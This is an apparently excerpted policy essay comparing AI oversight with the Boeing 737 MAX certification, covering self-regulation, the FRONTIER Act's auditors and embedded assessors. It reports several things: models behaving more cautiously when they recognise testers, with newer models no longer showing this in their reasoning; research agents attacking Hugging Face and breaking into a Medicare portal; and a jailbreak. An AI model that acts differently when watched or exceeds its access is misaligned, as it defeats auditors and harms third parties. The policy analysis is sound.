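Outside auditors struggle to keep up because their methods can stop working when a new generation of models arrives. Krywko's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an example from Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. Its researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models' behaviour varied somewhat with the user, and they answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but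 it matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a tester may behave better than it would with the public.

The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this was "no longer visible" in newer ones. An auditor who learned to look for that sign in older models could therefore wrongly conclude that a newer model was not adjusting its behaviour. Steinhardt said the field did not really know how to solve the problem.

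Hiring more auditors would help only partly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. If developers keep adding new kinds of work, auditors must keep finding people who understand it. Frequent releases also give auditors less time for each model.

### How quickly developers can withdraw and repair a model

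Most leading models run on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can change a model or withdraw it from every user within hours. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, and the model returned with a new safeguard 19 days later. The 737 MAX, by contrast, was out of service in the United States for 20 months.

The difference between 19 days and 20 months comes mostly from how long repairs took, rather than how fast anyone could stop the product. Once the FAA decided to ground the MAX, its order took effect the same day. The FAA identified seven safety issues that contributed to the crashes, and Boeing had to change the software so that it used both flight control computers at once. Tests of how the new design handled failures ran until August 2020. The agency also flew the aircraft, audited the software, tested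 it with airline crews and asked for public comment on the changes. It made the findings of compliance itself instead of delegating them to Boeing.

Airlines had to wait until then to start modifying their aircraft, one by one, and training their pilots. FAA staff also inspected every new MAX that Boeing had built since the grounding. A hosted model has its clearest advantage at this last stage, since one change reaches all users. An aircraft repair can also become a larger job while people wait for it. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that a separate problem with the MAX's engines could let smoke into the cockpit. The inspector general warned that installing a permanent fix would take more work as Boeing built more aircraft.

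But even if Boeing could have updated every MAX overnight, passengers would still have waited until November 2020 for the FAA to approve the new software. Most of the 20-month grounding was spent finding out what was wrong, redesigning the software and checking the result. AI developers have no general way to speed up this kind of work. Anthropic needed only 19 days because it knew which jailbreak to block and could test the new safeguard against it. A fault in how a model pursues its goals might take much longer to understand, and a filter on users' requests might not fix it.

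Frequent releases make it less disruptive to withdraw a model. If a developer replaced a model two weeks ago, it can usually bring the old one back, and customers lose little. Airlines had no such substitute for a grounded Boeing 737 MAX. Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each of its 34, or about $2.3 million a day in total. A developer with a good older model has less reason to wait for certainty before withdrawing a new one, as the FAA did before grounding the MAX.

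A hurried repair can also introduce new faults. In January 2020, the flight control computers on a MAX test aircraft failed to start properly after Boeing installed its revised software, although the software had started normally in simulators. In April, Boeing announced changes for two more software problems. One could have moved the stabiliser without the pilots' command, much as MCAS had done, although MCAS was not the cause. Boeing found these problems while the fleet was grounded. A developer that changes a hosted model for everyone at once may expose all its users to a new fault within hours. Trying the change on a small group first can reduce this risk, but it delays the repair for other users.

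### When a developer cannot withdraw a model in time

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. When the FAA grounded the MAX, 59 airlines operated all 387 MAX aircraft worldwide, and aviation authorities knew who those airlines were, but anyone can copy model weights without telling the developer. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the old one will keep it. Frequent releases make this worse because each downloadable model adds another version that the developer can never repair.

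Withdrawing public access also does nothing about a model that was never released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model. It could cause harm as soon as OpenAI ran it with tools and access to other computers, well before any release date. The time between public releases can therefore be a poor guide to how long a developer has to catch a dangerous fault, since a company might release models slowly and still run risky new ones internally every day.

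Developers can act quickly only on faults they know about. If OpenAI had noticed the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, it could have stopped the agent responsible at any time.

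## Whether the differences make the warning stronger or weaker

Boeing's delegated work took place alongside approval under a statute, common hazard classes, investigators with legal powers and a public crash record. Frontier AI has little of this. These differences could mean that AI developers' judgement of their own models deserves even less trust than Boeing's did, or that the two cases are too different to draw any lessons about AI from Boeing. Which conclusion is right depends on how each difference relates to the causes of the 737 MAX failure.

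### How philosophers judge arguments from analogy

In an argument from analogy, two things are alike in some known respects, one has a further feature, and we conclude that the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued that other planets might have life because they orbit the sun as Earth does, they turn on an axis, and several have moons.

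Counting the differences does not show how strong the Boeing warning is, because many similarities and differences have nothing to do with the conclusion. For example, "the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "the same length as", and swans of one colour tend to live in groups, but this is no reason to infer that lines of equal length do too. David Hume held that any departure from similarity weakens an argument from analogy in proportion. On that view, every safeguard that AI lacks would count against the warning, whether or not it was relevant.

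In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions, under which the known similarities must be causally connected to the feature in question and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. Hesse never defined "essential", and what is essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. To deal with this, Paul Bartha later proposed spelling out what produced the outcome in the known case, then asking whether anything about the new case would break that link. Bartha calls a difference that breaks it a critical disanalogy. Wings, for example, are not a critical disanalogy between a Boeing 737 and a language model, because they had no part in Boeing's failure to pass on a worrying simulator result.

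A difference can also make an argument stronger. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but the case for life then is stronger because cold makes life harder. Similarly, if the safeguards around Boeing made a disaster less likely, their absence from AI strengthens the warning.

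### Three claims within the warning

The Boeing warning combines three claims about causes, and the differences between aviation and AI affect each one differently.

1. Pressure: a company that judges its own product while competing to sell it leans towards release.
2. Reassurance: when a public body certifies a product, other people take less care themselves.
3. Dependence: an overseer that relies on a company for information loses the ability to check that company.

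### Commercial pressure without the safeguards

Boeing's judgement of MCAS failed even though the law required the FAA's approval, public rules ranked the hazards and investigators were sure to examine any crash. An AI developer under similar pressure, with fewer of these restraints, should be at least as likely to misjudge its product. This is an a fortiori argument: what happened under good conditions should happen all the more under worse ones. It depends on three assumptions:

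- The pressure on AI developers is about as strong as the pressure on Boeing.
- The safeguards in aviation did hinder bad judgement and did not add to it.
- AI developers face no other restraints that make up for the missing ones.

There is good evidence of pressure to release models. Lawfare argued in April 2026 that competition was producing a race to the bottom on safety, and pointed to prominent resignations from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also included rivals' behaviour in their frameworks as a reason to relax a requirement. But companies do not always give in. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 before it had proof that the model needed them, and it kept Mythos 5 from general sale. The evidence suggests that companies lean towards release, but that a company can resist if it accepts some disadvantage.

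The assumption about safeguards is partly wrong. The prospect of extra certification work gave Boeing employees a reason to play down how new MCAS was, and a company with no regulator would have had less reason to. Capability thresholds can similarly tempt a developer to find that its model falls below the level that requires costly safeguards. Still, the FAA's specialists did object to some features of the MAX, such as the rudder cables, before their managers overruled them. A developer with no outside specialists would not have heard even those objections.

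AI developers face restraints from customers, worried employees and concern for their reputations, but Boeing did too. Only restraints that Boeing lacked can offset the missing safeguards. The most important is probably the ability to withdraw a hosted model within hours, though this does more to limit the damage from a bad decision than to prevent one.

The a fortiori argument fails if commercial pressure leads to far fewer dangerous products in AI than in aviation. Suppose, for illustration, that it leads to 100 dangerous products per thousand in both industries, and that aviation's safeguards stop 80 of them while AI's weaker safeguards stop only 50. Then 20 reach the public in aviation and 50 in AI. But if pressure led to only 40 dangerous AI products per thousand, and the safeguards still stopped half, 20 would reach the public, the same as in aviation.

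A faulty flight-control system can kill everyone aboard an airliner, while many chatbot faults produce only a bad answer that the user ignores. The argument that the warning is stronger for AI supports trusting the developer's judgement less, but it doesn't show that AI will kill more people than aircraft do. The harm from a misjudgement depends on what the model can do and who can use it.

### Reassurance without a certificate

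The claim about reassurance comes partly from critics of regulation. In a commentary on the 737 MAX, the free-market Cato Institute argued that people who believe the government has approved everything on sale pay less attention to safety, so companies have less reason to compete on it. When lead paint turned up on toys imported from China, suppliers asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to regulate them more instead of switching to safer, more expensive American toys. On this view, delegation brings aviation closer to a free market than the public realises, but companies escape the scrutiny that customers would give them in an open free market.

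The MAX itself is weak evidence for this claim. Airlines and pilots did rely on the FAA's approval, but most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. It was absent from the manual, so even a more suspicious pilot could not have studied it. This makes it hard to separate the effect of misplaced trust from that of missing information.

Credit ratings are a better example. Clark and Hadfield recount that in the 1930s American regulators began to forbid banks to buy bonds that private agencies rated as speculative. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission linked the capital that brokers must hold to the ratings of a few approved agencies. Around the same time, the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Enron kept a high rating until it went bankrupt in 2001. The government had given private ratings official weight without checking whether they were any good, and by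 2008 so many rules relied on them that regulators could hardly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval.

No public body certifies frontier models, so this part of the warning is weaker for AI. Customers who know this have a reason to test the models themselves. Amazon's researchers did something like this when they found the jailbreak in Fable 5.

But a customer's caution does not protect people who never chose the product. Passengers who distrust an aircraft can refuse to board. Hugging Face had no such choice before OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test, and neither did the Australian agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into. The Cato Institute's argument is much stronger for toys and aircraft, where the buyers or their families bear most of the risk, than for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

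The claim about reassurance could also become more relevant if people start treating voluntary promises as seals of approval. The president signed the September accord alongside the companies, and an announcement that a model's developer has hired an outside auditor may sound much like certification. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

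The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns that light regulation may make the industry's existing behaviour look legitimate. Weak promises could have the same effect. If a bank or hospital accepted a company's safety framework in place of its own checks, it would be trusting a document that involved less outside work than an FAA certificate does. The accord is two months old, so it is too early to tell whether anyone relies on it this way.

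### Dependence without an overseer

The FAA relied on manufacturers for information long before it certified the MAX. Clark and Hadfield cite a government analysis of FAA audits from 2005 to 2008 that found 45 cases where the agency had missed failures in the certification of safety systems. In one, there was no evidence that anyone had run critical tests on a new engine component. In fiscal year 2014, the agency checked only 4% of the people in the supply chain who did certification work on its behalf.

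The claim that an overseer can lose its ability to check a company does not apply to most American releases, because frontier models do not need approval from any public body. It does apply to officials who now have smaller roles, such as those at the European AI Office, CAISI and the agencies that run the secret framework for access before release.

Officials who oversee AI start in a worse position than the FAA. The FAA had decades of experience with airliners and its own engineers, and it gradually gave up some of the independence they provided. AI officials may never gain that independence. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that private companies control most of the data and computing power that outside auditors need, and that CAISI works through voluntary agreements.

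A stronger legal duty might not solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. By contrast, even an understaffed FAA could have made Boeing wait for certification.

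One difference favours the AI overseer. The FAA cannot build its own 737, but an evaluator with access to a model can run thousands of its own tests without asking the developer for results. The UK AI Security Institute found an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 this way. Such an evaluator depends less on the developer, but still needs to know which internal models exist and how the developer uses them. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a tester.

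### The case for the sceptics

The FAA has delegated certification work throughout the period in which commercial aviation became extremely safe. Until the MAX, each new generation of the 737 had a lower rate of fatal crashes than the last. People talk about delegation on the MAX because the MAX crashed, and rarely mention it for aircraft that did not. A fair comparison would include all the products that manufacturers helped to certify, and the MAX looks like an exception among them.

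Aviation's safety record is a good reply to anyone who thines that delegation always fails. It is a weaker defence of AI companies, because aviation combined delegation with other safeguards. If FAA approval, hazard rules and crash investigations helped to produce the record, a sceptic cannot use it to support an industry that lacks them. To help AI developers, the sceptic would have to show that manufacturers' own judgement was the main reason for the record. The record alone is not enough to show this, since delegation and the other safeguards operated at the same time.

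Sceptics can also argue that aircraft and AI models do different things and fail in different ways. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats aviation as a useful example but says that AI's abilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure than they do about airworthiness. By Bartha's test, though, these differences do little to weaken the claim about pressure. They could even strengthen it, because a person under pressure can more easily reach a convenient answer when people disagree about how to measure the danger.

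Boeing faced legal liability and risks to its reputation, both of which can discipline a company without a regulator. Unless these pressures are stronger in AI, they don't explain why an AI company would judge its own products better than Boeing did. Liability may be weaker for the worst harms. In an essay on insurance for AI, Reddy explains that once the possible damages exceed everything a company owns, further spending on safety no longer reduces what it expects to pay. A company worth $100 billion loses everything whether an accident costs $200 billion or $2 trillion.

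The sceptics' best argument may be that the alternative, a certifying agency, has its own bias towards refusal, because it gets the blame when it approves something dangerous but seldom when it delays something useful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Critics blame its licensing process for much of this, although high costs and weak demand also discouraged utilities from applying. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, cites American environmental reviews, which sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects. RAND, in a study of seven American frameworks for security compliance, warned that overly strict requirements for AI could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. City Journal concludes that self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible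 rules for AI.

These drawbacks are real, and the Boeing warning does not address them. It gives a reason to distrust a company's judgement but does not show that a public agency would judge better. On the MAX, the agency's bias seems to have been the opposite, since its managers sometimes sided with Boeing and it kept the fleet flying after the first crash. A person could reasonably accept the warning and still oppose a licensing agency.

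### Voluntary initiatives in aviation and nuclear power

If industries can make themselves safer through voluntary work, AI's lack of binding rules may matter less. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power and drew four lessons from each. They found that groups of companies working together were key to improving safety in both industries. They argue that similar groups could use AI companies' expertise to address new risks without overburdening those companies.

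Aviation's best-known example is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government study data and agree on improvements. ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation* credits it with cutting a fatality rate that had been hard to reduce by more than 80% in under ten years. *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety*, from the pilots' union ALPA, attributes the gains largely to pilots and airlines. Millam (2016), in *Big Brother vs. Safety*, says the improvements came without the government pushing for legislation.

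However, the FAA belonged to CAST and regulated the other members throughout. In an announcement carried by AviationPros, *FAA and Industry Move Forward on US Air Carrier Training*, the FAA credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The agency has an interest in praising its own regulations, just as the pilots' union has an interest in praising pilots. The 80% is hard to divide among these factors.

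Confidential reporting of near misses depends more clearly on a regulator. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot who has used NASA's system credits its neutrality and limited immunity for its success. Immunity matters to pilots because a regulator could otherwise punish them. If AI developers set up a similar scheme in a country where no agency could penalise them, immunity would be worthless.

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants. A federal law also obliges operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident at any plant, so each has a financial reason to care how the others behave. Even so, INPO sometimes needed the regulator's help. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the utility changed its senior management only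 after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

Finance has a similar arrangement. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how brokers wrote rules, inspected firms and expelled members through their own organisation, while the SEC supervised that organisation and reviewed its rules. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Steele, 2026) concludes that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that helps its members manage risk. According to Lawfare, it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervision.

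In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) disagrees with those who put their hopes in voluntary safety work. He is concerned with how to make AI companies decide in the public interest. He is blunter in *The empty national AI policy framework*, where he writes, "Power does not regulate itself."

Wheeler disagrees with Simpson and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Simpson and colleagues also make two recommendations to national regulators, and Wheeler's position allows for voluntary work to be useful. The important distinction is whether a safety measure pays for itself. ISHN reports that CAST improved productivity as well as safety, and remarks that improvements which hurt profits seldom last. Airlines gladly share a lesson that prevents crashes at little cost. The Boeing warning is about the harder case, in which a company must delay or redesign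 a product it badly wants to sell. CAST's success is weak evidence about that case, while Peach Bottom suggests that a regulator may have to step in.

Voluntary practices can also come before law. Wildeford argues that showing a practice works voluntarily is crucial to making it law, and that airlines adopted some practices before the FAA required them. AI has begun to follow this path in California, which made the companies' safety frameworks a legal duty.

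### The 737 MAX with one safeguard removed at a time

Another way to test the warning is to imagine the 737 MAX with one safeguard removed at a time and ask what would have happened to the MCAS fault. The answers are judgements that nobody can check, but they help separate safeguards that prevent a fault from those that reveal it.

| Safeguard removed | Would the fault have been likelier? | When would people have found it? |
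|---|---|---|
| Legal approval | Slightly | At about the same time, but the repair might have been worse |
| Hazard classes | Somewhat | At about the same time, with Boeing's error harder to prove |
| Flight recorders and investigators' powers | Not directly | Later, perhaps after more crashes |
| Public counts of crashes and flights | No | At almost the same time |
| Visible crashes | No | Much later, or never |

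Boeing would probably have built much the same aircraft if it had not needed legal approval, because the FAA did not catch the fault. Approval mattered more after the crashes. Boeing still believed after the first crash that it had complied with the rules, and it might otherwise have released a quick software change. The long grounding gave it time to find more faults in the software. Airlines and passengers might have forced a pause without the FAA, but they could not have judged whether the fix was good enough.

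Hazard classes gave Boeing's engineers a common scale for rating hazards, which a test pilot used in 2012 to call a slow response to MCAS "catastrophic". That warning did not change the design, so the lack of a scale might have made little difference to the MAX, but a similar warning might have prevented a fault on another aircraft. The classes also let critics point to a definition that Boeing had misapplied, rather than complain only in general terms that MCAS was dangerous.

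Taking away flight recorders and investigators changes the story much more. The FAA could act within days of the Lion Air crash because divers quickly recovered the flight data recorder. Without those data, people might have blamed the airline, whose maintenance records had pages missing. The second crash would have raised suspicion because the two flights followed similar paths, but engineers would have struggled to prove that the software was responsible, and more aircraft might have flown with it in the meantime.

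The public counts matter least here, because two crashes of a new airliner within five months would have alarmed people even if nobody had calculated the crash rate.

Suppose the flaw in the MAX had released traces of a chemical into the cabin instead of pushing the nose down, and this slightly raised each passenger's risk of cancer twenty years later. With no crash, there would be no wreckage or recorder data, and no investigation would begin. Unless someone later compared the health of large groups of passengers, the only real chance to find the flaw would be the approval process before the aircraft entered service, and that process did little to stop MCAS.

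Considering the loss of one safeguard at a time also understates the effect of losing several, because the safeguards depend on one another. Flight recorders are more useful when investigators can demand them, and an investigation achieves more when a regulator can order repairs. AI developers keep logs, but no public body has a general right to examine them after an incident, and few regulators could order a repair.

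### Fast releases and unseen harms

Frequent releases affect all three parts of the warning. A developer that launches a model every few weeks is tempted to cut a test short far more often than Boeing was. People may rely on an assessment of a model that has since changed, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Overseers who spend most of their time keeping up with launches will also depend more on what developers tell them. But a short delay matters less when another model is due soon, and being able to withdraw a model makes some mistakes less harmful, though it might also tempt a developer to release first and check later.

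Companies are less likely to face consequences for harms that nobody notices. Boeing's executives knew that a crash would make headlines and lead to an investigation. A developer whose model gave slightly bad advice to millions of people might never face a complaint. If nobody noticed the harm, the developer's reputation would not suffer and no victim would know to sue, so the developer would have less reason to resist the pressure to release.

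It is plausible that AI developers are more likely than Boeing to release something dangerous, but this depends on how strong the pressure is and how many dangerous models developers would otherwise build, and no one has measured either well. There is better evidence for a separate conclusion, that outsiders would know less about a failure if it happened, because that evidence comes from missing institutions and from incidents that developers themselves found months late.

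The number of dangerous products is easy to confuse with the number of publicly known failures. In the invented example, 20 of every thousand aircraft products and 50 of every thousand AI models are dangerous. If 95% of the aviation failures became public, people would hear of 19. If only 30% of the AI failures did, they would hear of 15, and AI would appear safer despite having two and a half times as many dangerous products.

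## Whether outside auditors would restore the comparison

The comparison with Boeing is weakest on oversight, because aviation had an overseer and AI has none, but that difference is shrinking. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside assessors work inside their offices, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed auditors. Outside checking should make a bad release less likely. It would also make AI oversight more like aviation's, including some of the arrangements that failed on the 737 MAX.

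### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report critical safety incidents |
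| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system and have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. The official could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

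In the annual audit, an outside firm would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records, and the developer would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

Boeing might have passed an audit of this kind, since the inspector general found that the company and the FAA had followed the established process on the 737 MAX. The bill would go further for very large developers by requiring each to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the developer followed them. Its work would cover models the developer used only internally, like the one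 behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. The bill itself does not require the developer to make the corrections, but it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when a correction is mandatory.

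At the pace Google set in the autumn, a developer would release between 11 and 15 models in six months. The bill partly allows for this by requiring the IVO to report within seven days of concluding that new information or a new ability undermines an earlier favourable finding.

Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and the bill makes no exception for losing control during a test. The bill would therefore probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, which California's law did not. But the reports would be confidential, and Congress would receive only an anonymised yearly summary.

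### Benefits weighed against catastrophe

An independent verification organization (IVO) would have to decide whether, with the developer's safeguards in place, a model's expected benefits outweighed its expected catastrophic losses. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so the model would pass. If the IVO put the chance at 3%, the expected loss would be $300 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely enough to choose between those figures. Two honest IVOs could therefore disagree, and a developer would have a reason to hire the one with the lower estimate.

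The FAA requires a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, however useful the aircraft is. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass. There is a case for that, because holding back a model that would speed up medical research would also lead to deaths, and a limit of one in a billion might rule out every frontier model. But the Act's test simply weighs benefits against harms, even though the people who benefit from a model may not be the people a disaster would kill.

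### Emergency orders and state law

If an IVO decided that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

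These rules would address much of the criticism of the government's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The bill would make such orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose, although it might give a different reason for sending one. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might learn the reasons for a short suspension only after it had ended.

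The bill would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk rules on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. But the federal duty to have a framework would begin a year after enactment, and the bill sets no such delay for the ban on state rules. During that year, a developer might have no legal duty in the United States to publish or follow a framework.

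The bill's prospects are uncertain. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees on the day Obernolte introduced it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it did not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

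### IVOs and Boeing's ODA unit

An IVO would do some of the same work as Boeing's ODA unit, but from outside the company.

| | Boeing's ODA unit | IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Boeing | Presumably the developer, which hires the IVO |
| Who employs the checkers | Boeing | The IVO |
| Who licenses them | FAA | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who sees the records | The unit; the FAA can inspect them at any time | The IVO; officials can demand its full report and supporting material |
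| Who can stop a release | FAA, by refusing the certificate | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |

IVOs would still depend on the companies they audit, though to a lesser degree. Few companies are big enough to need an IVO, so losing one client might cost an IVO much of its income. The bill would make IVOs disclose their funding and demonstrate their independence from the industry, but it would not stop a developer from replacing an IVO whose reports it disliked. The Under Secretary's rules might.

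The licensor could also lack expertise, as the FAA did on MCAS. Each licence applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to decide whether they were adequate. The Under Secretary would be starting a new office, without the FAA's long experience. Expert panels could advise on licences, which would help if enough experts were free of ties to the companies. The Under Secretary would also have little protection from political pressure, and Congress might be unable to provide more after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

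The main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This works only if somebody discovers the failure and there are enough other IVOs to take over the work. Regulators faced a similar lack of alternatives with the credit rating agencies. Victims of a catastrophe could seldom sue an IVO, because they would need clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. That protection might persuade cautious firms to enter the business, but it would remove one of their reasons to be careful.

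Government licences for verifiers could also give the public false confidence if customers mistook a favourable report for official approval of the model.

Using IVOs would mostly remove the other problems seen at Boeing. A developer's managers could not discipline an IVO's staff or decide their promotions, and the IVO would report directly to the government. Its lead assessor would have to certify that the report left out nothing material, whereas Boeing's representatives were not required to disclose the 2012 simulator result.

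But the representatives knew about that result because they worked at Boeing. An outside firm that asked for documents twice a year might never have heard of it. Being close to a company's daily work makes it easier for a verifier to learn about problems but harder to stay independent.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors try to combine access with independence. They work on the developer's premises and can see some of its internal systems, but another organisation employs them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and stands to gain work from this conclusion, but the attack does support it.

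Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and details of its models' architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

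Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies. An IVO that depended on its clients' fees would find it harder to be as independent. METR's right to publish has also improved quickly since June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

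Some critics think METR cannot check Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which are better than such a critic might have expected, but the point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank cannot send its examiners away.

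OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

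Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail:

- OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessors' work.
- OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests it refused.
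- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

The restriction on internal models is serious. If Transluce found that such a model was prone to the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. The committee could act on the finding, so the work might still prevent harm, but outsiders could not tell whether it had acted.

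OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors, and thinks OpenAI may have met its weaker commitment under the White House Accord.

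Neither company's assessors can block a model's release. They can tell the public more than Boeing's representatives could, but those representatives could refuse to sign a finding that Boeing needed, and the FAA could refuse the certificate.

### What an auditor could check before standards exist

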